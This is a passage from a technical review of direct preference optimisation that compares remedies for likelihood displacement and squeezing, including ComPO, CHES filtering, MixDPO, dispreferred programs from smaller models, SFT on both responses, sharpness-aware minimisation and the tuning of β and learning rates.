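ComPO used only 100 difficult pairs in each case. It did not help on every benchmark, as Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Its effect on likelihoods was very small. In the largest change reported for one Llama pair, the log-probability of the preferred response rose by 0.03 and that of the dispreferred response fell by 0.11. ComPO is therefore better described as a small correction after DPO than as a replacement for it.

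Difficult pairs, by this definition, did little harm in ordinary DPO, since removing them made almost no difference by itself. A Mistral model trained with DPO on every pair and then with ComPO scored 27.0%, compared with 27.1% when the difficult pairs were removed first (with 3,300 random changes per pair).

These results conflict less with those of Razin and colleagues than they seem to. CHES scores, rating gaps and log-probability gaps can each pick out different pairs. When Pang and colleagues chose the pairs for SFT by the distance between the responses' embeddings instead of by ratings, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate was 8.8%, no better than DPO's. MixDPO and CHES filtering are both based on the idea that the DPO loss suits some pairs badly. CHES filtering discards those pairs, while MixDPO uses them for SFT, and the better choice may depend on the task. A pair of refusals gives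 DPO little useful contrast, but the preferred refusal is still a good example for SFT. CHES filtering helped with refusals but not with UltraFeedback, which makes sense if displacement is mostly benign in general instruction following.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

The squeezing effect is a reason to train on the model's own responses. DPO causes squeezing when it lowers the probability of a response that is already very unlikely, and the model's own responses are less often that unlikely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains why on-policy training often works better, but they did not test the explanation by comparing on-policy with off-policy data.

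In two 2024 papers, one by Guo, Zhang and colleagues and one by Tajwar and colleagues, on-policy methods often did better than off-policy ones. The methods compared can differ in more than the likelihood of the responses. For example, Guo and colleagues' method collects new labels for the current policy's responses during training, which also provides more recent information about the model's mistakes.

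Other results are mixed. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* cites Li and Khashabi (2025), who found that the effect of mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs depends on the task. It also cites *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, where the quality of the preferred responses often mattered more than adding on-policy data. In the mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues, training on fully on-policy pairs produced the best answers, but these were the only pairs whose preferred responses became less likely.

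The refusal experiment shows why on-policy data are not enough. Sampling both responses from the model made the dispreferred responses likely, which should have weakened squeezing, but most pairs then contained two refusals. The two refusals had similar hidden embeddings, and separating them could move the embeddings towards compliance.

Off-policy data also have risks. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* cites *More is Less* (2025), which found that safety training on pairs with responses from several models can lead a policy to learn superficial shortcuts. For example, if refusals tend to come from one model and harmful answers from another, the policy could lower the loss by learning the difference in style. The gold pairs did not cause a drop in refusals, but other mixtures might.

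### Dispreferred responses from smaller models

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* varies only the source of the dispreferred response. The researchers first used SFT to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on correct programs written by GPT-4o. They then ran DPO on 24,248 new programming problems. The preferred response was always a correct GPT-4o program, and the dispreferred response was a program that failed at least one test. The failing program came from the model after SFT, from the original model of the same size, or from a smaller model.

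The table shows average success rates on 5,000 held-out problems.

| Model being trained | Before DPO | Failures from the model itself | Failures from the original model | Failures from the best smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.9% | 67.5% |

All 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model beat both alternatives. Training the 7B and 14B models on their own failures made them worse than before DPO. Sampling from smaller models also took only an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% of the computation needed with the original model of the same size. In mathematics, the best smaller Qwen model also beat both alternatives at every size, by 0.9 to 1.9 points on MATH-500 and by 2.9 to 8.7 points on AIME, a harder competition test with far fewer problems.

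A second experiment varied likelihood more directly. Five models each wrote eight candidate failures per problem, and the researchers selected among these by their likelihood under the 14B reference model. The selected failures had to pass the same share of tests and have similar lengths. The less likely failures gave better results for all five models that wrote them. With failures from the 1.5B model, the success rate was 63.1% using the less likely ones and 61.9% using the more likely ones.

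This is hard to reconcile with the squeezing account, which predicts more damage from pushing down unlikely responses. The conflict is partly a matter of degree. Under the 14B reference model, a typical token had a probability of about 0.68 in failures from the smallest source, a 0.5B model, and 0.92 in the 14B model's own failures. The squeezing effect is strongest for very improbable tokens, and neither figure is that low, although an average can hide a few such tokens.

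A test with gibberish is harder to explain. Replacing the failed programs with meaningless text of the same length gave success rates at least as high as extra SFT on the preferred programs alone. DPO lowered the likelihood of the gibberish more than that of real failures, yet this did no visible damage. One explanation is that gibberish is so easy to tell apart from a program that its pairs soon lose most of their weight in the gradient. Real failures still worked better than gibberish, even when paired with the wrong problems. Useful dispreferred responses therefore seem to need some connection to the task.

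Displacement does not explain which source worked best. In the 14B model, preferred programs lost log-probability with all six sources:

| Source of the failures | Change in preferred log-probability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −6.8 | 58.2% |
| 0.5B | −6.7 | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | −10.9 | 62.0% |
| 3B | −10.2 | 62.6% |
| 7B | −8.8 | 61.6% |
| Original 14B model | −8.2 | 59.6% |

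The researchers also tried reward calibration, which rebalances the two gradients. With failures from the 3B model, it reduced the fall in preferred log-probability from 10.2 to 5.9, but the success rate with greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) stayed at 64.3%. For tasks with checkable answers, these experiments are good evidence for trying a smaller model as the source of failures, but poor evidence that doing so prevents displacement.

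### Supervised fine-tuning on both responses

Ren and Sutherland propose changing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that comes before DPO. Developers normally use SFT on the preferred responses alone, which leaves the dispreferred ones relatively unlikely. Ren and Sutherland used it on both, so that the dispreferred responses would already be plausible under the model when DPO began pushing them down. This slowed both the fall in the responses' likelihoods during DPO and the rise in the likelihood of the model's top outputs.

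The two approaches were compared after two epochs of SFT and equal amounts of DPO. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the answers of the model trained on both responses.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The new method starts slightly behind the usual one, as we should expect after training a model to imitate worse answers. It then overtakes the usual method, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the judges disagree by 9 to 14 points once DPO has begun. The higher win rate could also come from the usual method getting worse after several epochs rather than the new one improving. Comparing the best checkpoint from each method would be a fairer test.

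The result also does not show that squeezing was the problem, because SFT on the dispreferred responses tends to shrink their gradients, which should weaken gradient entanglement as well.

The method also seems a poor choice for safety data, where the dispreferred response may be a harmful answer. The quality of the responses matters for ordinary data too. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on UltraFeedback without DPO, Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7% to 0.3% with preferred responses only and to 0.2% with both preferred and dispreferred responses. These scores may partly reflect bad training settings, but they are a reason to evaluate the model before DPO.

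### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Luo and colleagues applied sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to DPO in work published at ICLR 2026. At each step, SAM first moves the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss changes slowly.

Their analysis shows that the direction of the first move matters. When the update raises a response's likelihood, first making that response less likely (a higher −log p) limits the model's top competing choice. When the update lowers a response's likelihood, the first move has to make that response more likely, or squeezing gets worse. A move that raises the DPO loss meets both conditions, because it makes the preferred response less likely and the dispreferred response more likely before the gradient is computed.

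The earlier four-token example, in which a step pushes down D, shows the size of the effect:

| Token | Before | Ordinary step | Step with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0023 |

(The SAM column uses the formula that Luo and colleagues derived, with an illustrative correction strength of 1.)

SAM reduces the top token's gain by about 30%. The correction depends on the curvature of the loss, which is close to zero once one token has nearly all the probability, so SAM should help least where the predictions are already very concentrated.

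Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training because it calculates two gradients per step. Luo and colleagues use a version that perturbs only the output layer and adds almost no computation. They report consistent improvements over DPO with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT, and say that the method also works with other DPO variants. Their theory holds the model's internal representation fixed, so it gives no reason to expect the method to protect against the changes in hidden embeddings that probably caused the loss of refusals.

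### Choosing β, the learning rate and the stopping point

The learning rate and β mainly determine how far training goes and which pairs continue to influence it. Published settings vary widely. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Pang and colleagues used β = 0.01 for MixDPO, with learning rates of 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-7B. Both papers trained for one epoch. At a margin of 30, a pair's weight is 0.05 with β = 0.1 but 0.43 with β = 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start. With the smaller β, the loss therefore does little to slow training, so how far training goes depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps. One epoch of UltraFeedback at a batch size of 128 is about 480 steps.

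The best learning rates for Llama and Mistral differed by a factor of five, although the models are similar in size. A developer who copies settings from another model could easily make the updates too large. Since β also affects the size of the updates, tuning it together with the learning rate is safer.

Samples from the policy can help control the step size. Chen and colleagues did this in an online version of ComPO, which measures the average log-ratio per token of the policy's own responses and takes smaller steps when this average exceeds a threshold. Unlike the DPO loss, this measure covers responses absent from the training data. Using it to control the step size raised length-adjusted win rates from 16.2% to 17.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 12.4% to 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 40.0% to 42.1% for Gemma-3-4B-it. They tested it only with ComPO, but a similar control should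 be possible in DPO, though it would require some sampling.

Answers can start to get worse within the first epoch while the loss is still falling, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints during that epoch and compare samples from each, including answers to unsafe requests if refusals matter. A fall in the preferred log-ratio is a reason to check which responses have become more likely, but not a reason on its own to stop training, since the 14B programming model improved despite such a fall.
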